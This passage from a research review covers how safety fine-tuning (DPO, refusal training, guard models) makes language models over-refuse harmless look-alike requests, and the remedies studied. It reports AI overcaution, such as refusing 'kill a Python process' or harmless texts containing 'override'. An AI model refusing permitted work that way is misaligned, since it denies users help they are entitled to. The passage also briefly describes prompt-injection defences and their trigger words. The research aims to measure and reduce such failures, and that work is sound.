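If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If $H^-$ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means the model represents the two replies more similarly. On two general preference datasets, pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred reply. The number of characters that differed between the replies didn't predict the drops.

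Discarding most of the data fixed the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made both chatbots refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more was kept. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

This failure is weak evidence against negative examples that are actually harmful. A refusal contrasts clearly with dangerous instructions, and pairs of that kind tended to get low scores. The risk is greater for developers who generate pairs automatically from a chatbot that is already fairly safe. The safer the chatbot becomes, the more of its pairs will consist of two refusals.

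### Displacement without lost refusals

The lost probability doesn't always go to harmful replies. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied DPO to models from eight families, using a publicly available safety dataset. Attacks succeeded much less often afterwards, but the models refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. The preferred replies also became much less likely during training in Gemma-2, the one model where they tracked this.

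Their own method, Suan, adds a term for each of the two replies:

$$\log \cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

This is zero if the reply is as likely as in the reference model, and grows as the reply becomes more or less likely. The preferred reply therefore can't lose much probability without raising the loss. Suan came close to DPO's safety with much less over-refusal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches more directly for small changes to the model that make the preferred reply more likely and the other one less likely at the same time.

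### Why harmless look-alikes get refused

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program, but a safety-trained chatbot may refuse it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace such refusals to the way one training example affects the model's other replies. Each example moves the model's weights in some direction, called a gradient. Training the model to refuse prompt $x$ makes it more likely to refuse another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to how well their gradients align, which in simplified form is

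$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto g(x') \cdot g(x)$$

Suppose the gradient is (4, 1) for a request to kill a neighbour, (3, 2) for the Python question and (0, 1) for a question about hurricanes. Training on the first request then pushes the Python question towards refusal with a strength of 14 and the hurricane question with a strength of 1.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled them, and all three ended up refusing more than 20% of these look-alikes. The researchers compared the gradients for the two kinds of prompt in the smallest model and found them very similar throughout training, so ordinary safety training did not separate the two.

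Their remedy is to add a contrastive stage before the safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and 500 harmful prompts, all without replies. At a middle layer, a contrastive loss pulls together the representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes the two kinds apart, most strongly where they are most alike. The layers after that one stay frozen. The safety training then proceeds as usual.

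The table compares this method with ordinary safety training and with just adding the look-alikes and good answers to the training data. The second column of figures averages four other benchmarks of harmless look-alikes, weighted equally.

| Model and training | XSTest answered | Other look-alikes answered | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 73% | 78% | 72% |
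| Look-alikes added | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| Contrastive stage first | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66% | 72% | 95% |
| Look-alikes added | 74% | 78% | 95% |
| Contrastive stage first | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| Look-alikes added | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| Contrastive stage first | 93% | 92% | 91% |

The XSTest scores are inflated because the model trained on those prompts, but its scores on the other benchmarks, which were new to it, also rose by about 10 points or more, with little or no loss of safety. This is good evidence that contrasting examples can teach a model the boundary between harmful and harmless. But the contrast is between prompts, so the result doesn't show that examples of harmful replies would help in the same way.

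The comparison with added look-alikes may be a bit unfair, because those 250 prompts made up only about 1% of the training data. Even after training on answers to these prompts, the models still refused 16–26% of them. A larger share might have worked better. The contrastive stage also lowered Llama's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%. A judge model rated the two larger models' answers above those from ordinary safety training only 46% of the time.

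### Adding look-alikes to the training data

In the earlier Earth Mover's Distance study, Lu and colleagues' models became about as over-cautious without any examples of refusals to learn from, even though the team had suspected that models refuse look-alikes because their training data is full of such examples.

The team then took the alarming words from its harmful prompts and had one model write five harmless prompts for each word, 3,335 in all, and another model answer them. Llama 7B was less safe with these answers in its training data than without them. When the researchers increased the weight of the penalty on harmful answers, the model began to give non-English answers.

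They suspect that the machine-written data degraded the model. Another possible explanation is that learning to answer look-alikes also makes a model more willing to answer harmful prompts, if gradients for the two kinds of prompts are as similar as the later study found. The look-alikes outnumbered the harmful examples by more than three to one. The non-English answers appeared only with a stronger penalty, so they may be related to the incoherence that penalties caused in the small BlenderBot.

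Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had more success by staying closer to the harmful prompts, removing only the harmful intent from each. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. After training only on refusals, a Llama 3 model without earlier safeguards refused all of these harmless versions. It refused even a vaguer version, about safely obtaining documents from an office, 96% of the time. The words in these prompts aren't alarming, so a model can learn to refuse prompts containing ordinary words just because those words appeared in harmful requests.

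The team then used 248 of the harmless versions, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the safety training.

| Harmless training data | Maths problems refused | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched prompts | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts did far better than a dataset almost 90 times larger, though with some loss of safety. The results in the middle row are so poor that the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Lu, Xu and colleagues used a similar number of instructions from the same collection, and their models refused far fewer look-alikes. All these figures come from counting refusal phrases, so an evasive reply without one would count as an answer.

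How closely the matched prompts resemble the harmful ones seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with looser paraphrases, refusals on a set of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The 3,335 look-alikes in the Earth Mover's Distance study shared only one word with a harmful prompt, which may partly explain why they worked so poorly.

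### Whether blocklists and filters share the fault

A blocklist can't avoid over-refusal, because its only rule is that certain words are dangerous. Any list that includes "kill" will block the Python question, though a developer can at least find the entry and delete it.

Filters learn similar rules from data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. They inserted words common in such attacks, such as "override", into harmless prompts. A single word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a random technical term of similar length had no such effect. This happened both in chatbots fine-tuned to resist attacks and in separate filters.

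Negative examples narrowed the rule in one of those chatbots but did not remove it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares two defences on 61 harmless texts that contain words like "ignore" and "override". StruQ, which imitates good replies, refused about 70% of them, including an instruction for ignoring blank spaces when comparing files. SecAlign uses DPO, and its training data included harmless security documents marked as safe. It refused only 3–7% of texts with such words on ordinary subjects, but 45–65% of those about security.

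Guard models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that as harmless prompts included more alarming words, false alarms rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite Guardian and from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. The researchers also fed guard models a harmless question about credit card details one word at a time. The phrase "credit card details" largely decided the verdict, and moving it within the question could reverse the verdict.

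Filters avoid the other two problems. A classifier only labels text, so training it on insecure code can't teach it to write insecure code. It also has only two labels, so any probability taken from "safe" goes to "unsafe".

Lek and colleagues blame such shortcuts on training guard models to predict only a one-word verdict. Their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how likely the whole text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and computes

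$$\log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

In "I felt like an idiot, I left my keys in the car", the word "idiot" might add 2 to the filter's score, while the rest of the sentence subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the filter lets the message through. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 score of the filters tested on seven benchmarks absent from its training, and it was less prone to flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words.
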